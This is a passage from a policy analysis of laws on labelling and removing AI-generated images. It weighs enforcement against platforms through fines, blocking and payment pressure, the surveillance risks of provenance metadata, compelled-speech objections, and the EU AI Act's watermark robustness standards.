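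The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove an intimate image, real or synthetic, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. It doesn't require labels. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the Act, which has no size threshold and so covers small forums that fall outside the EU's and California's rules for platforms. It also fits the harm better than labeling does, because a victim doesn't have to show which tool made the picture. But the victim must first discover the image, which is unlikely if it circulates in a closed Telegram group.

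### What has happened to services that refused

No regulator is known to have punished a low-moderation platform for ignoring provenance marks, so the best evidence comes from disputes about other content.

Fines alone have achieved least against companies with no presence in the country that imposes them. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, fined 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for failing to answer requests for information under the Online Safety Act, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. 4chan's lawyers had already said that it would not pay, and 4chan sued Ofcom in an American court, arguing that British law doesn't apply to it. Gab blocked visitors from Britain in March 2025. The block keeps Gab's unlabelled posts from people in Britain, except those who use a virtual private network, but it doesn't add labels to any posts.

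The size of a fine isn't decisive either. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act over its paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. X challenged the decision in court. Like a labelling dispute, the case concerned transparency rather than removal. The fine came about two years after the Commission opened its investigation, and a company could go on ignoring marks for as long.

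Blocking has worked faster. In March 2022, a judge of Brazil's Supreme Court ordered a block on Telegram after it ignored court orders. Within two days Telegram had complied and appointed a representative in Brazil, and the judge withdrew the block. Telegram also told the court that it would monitor the country's 100 most popular channels and mark some posts as inaccurate. This may be the clearest sign that a low-moderation platform can label posts if the alternative is losing a large market.

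X held out longer. Brazil blocked it on 30 August 2024, after it refused to suspend accounts and had no legal representative in the country. X complied on both points, paid fines of about $5 million, and returned on 8 October. In the meantime, more than two million people joined Bluesky, most of them Brazilian. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026 during the scandal over undressed pictures, and X tightened the tool's rules within days. Other governments were also threatening action, so the change can't be attributed to the blocks alone.

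Blocking a service merely because it doesn't read provenance manifests would be hard to justify. Brazil's order cut off millions of lawful users and threatened heavy daily fines for people who used virtual private networks to get around it. A court might accept those effects when a service defies criminal orders.

French police arrested Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, in August 2024. The next month Telegram said it would give the phone numbers and internet addresses of rule-breakers to authorities with valid legal requests. By its own count, it answered 14 American requests in the first nine months of 2024 and about 900 over the whole year. Personal liability clearly changed how Telegram deals with the police, but its moderation changed less, judging by the harassment groups that reopened within hours in 2026.

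Companies that a service depends on can act faster than regulators. Apple removed Parler from its app store in January 2021 and let it back that spring after it agreed to moderate more. On iPhones, the app then hid posts that its filter classed as hate speech, while users on other devices could click past a warning label to see them. Pornhub deleted millions of videos from unverified users in December 2020, when Visa and Mastercard stopped handling its payments. In May 2025 Civitai, a site that hosts image models, banned models of real people under pressure from its payment processors, which probably made such models harder for casual users to find.

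App stores and card companies could in principle require apps to preserve marks. This would affect Telegram, which most of its users open on a phone, but not 4chan, which works in any browser. However, few people would want Apple or Visa to decide which platforms are acceptable, and neither has to give reasons as a court does. China's measures at least give the app stores' role a legal basis.

### Surveillance of people who film and publish

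Human rights groups worry that a duty to record where a file came from will become a duty to record who made it. The danger depends largely on what the mark contains. A mark that identifies only the tool doesn't reveal who used it, but a camera's record of the model, date and time could help the police narrow down who filmed a protest.

European rules partly answer the objection. The Commission says that marking concerns how the content was made, not who made it, and that companies should not process information about the creator for this purpose. They must delete any other personal data once the check is finished. A hidden code identifying each user, like the one Guan and colleagues propose, would therefore be hard to reconcile with Article 50. The code of practice also advises signatories to leave private information out of the signed metadata.

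China's measures show that the fear of being identified is reasonable. They let a toolmaker supply output without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility, but the company must then keep a record of that user for at least six months. California's device rules pose a smaller risk because they bind manufacturers rather than photographers, who can turn off the default provenance setting. But a witness has to know about the setting before filming, and most people never change defaults. Manufacturers could reduce the risk by asking owners to choose the setting when they first open the camera, or by leaving out the exact time.

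### Compelled speech

In the United States, a law that makes people add a statement to their own speech must satisfy the First Amendment. In 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on deceptive election content, one on free-speech grounds and the other because it conflicted with the federal statute that protects platforms from liability for users' posts. In an earlier ruling, the same judge objected that the required label would have filled the whole screen of one parody video. Pillsbury also mentions challenges to California's AI-content laws over free speech, platform liability and the limits of state authority.

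The Transparency Act seems easier to defend than those laws because it asks a platform to display a fact already recorded in the file, while they required people to decide whether a post was deceptive. American courts have long allowed governments to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial settings. A platform could still argue that an "AI" notice is controversial, and it would have some evidence, since labels also make people doubt true posts. A notice that reads "This file contains a record from an AI tool" could therefore be safer in court than one that reads "misleading", though experiments suggest that it would also change fewer minds.

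The EU's labelling rules partly address the free-speech objection by exempting private individuals and letting artists and satirists use a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work. Removal laws carry a greater risk to speech than labelling laws, because a post that is labelled by mistake stays visible. The Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove a reported image and gives the person who posted it no formal way to contest the request, so a cautious platform may delete lawful pictures.

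### Demands that no technology can meet

The AI Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. The Commission interprets robustness to include resistance to deliberate attacks as well as ordinary editing. Since determined people can usually remove a watermark, a strict regulator could find almost every company in breach. Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that the code's drafters accept that no single technique meets all four requirements.

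The law requires marks to meet these standards only as far as is technically feasible. The Commission explains that a company need not use a technique that nobody has yet developed or put on the market. The test is objective, so a company can't excuse itself by saying it lacks the skill to do what others already do. The test also takes costs into account. The objection that the law demands the impossible therefore fails as an argument against having the law, but it shows how much the law leaves to regulators. A manifest plus a watermark that survives screenshots is already feasible for photographs, while very little may be feasible for a short text message.

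National authorities will do most of the enforcing, and Garina expects much to depend on how they interpret the rules. Slaughter and May describe a case in which a company marks a deepfake properly, someone strips the mark, and the unmarked copy spreads. It is unclear who would be liable. The toolmaker has probably done what was feasible, the platform isn't bound by Article 50, and the person who removed the mark may be anonymous. If regulators blamed the toolmaker, they would be punishing companies that mark their output for what other people do to evade the law.
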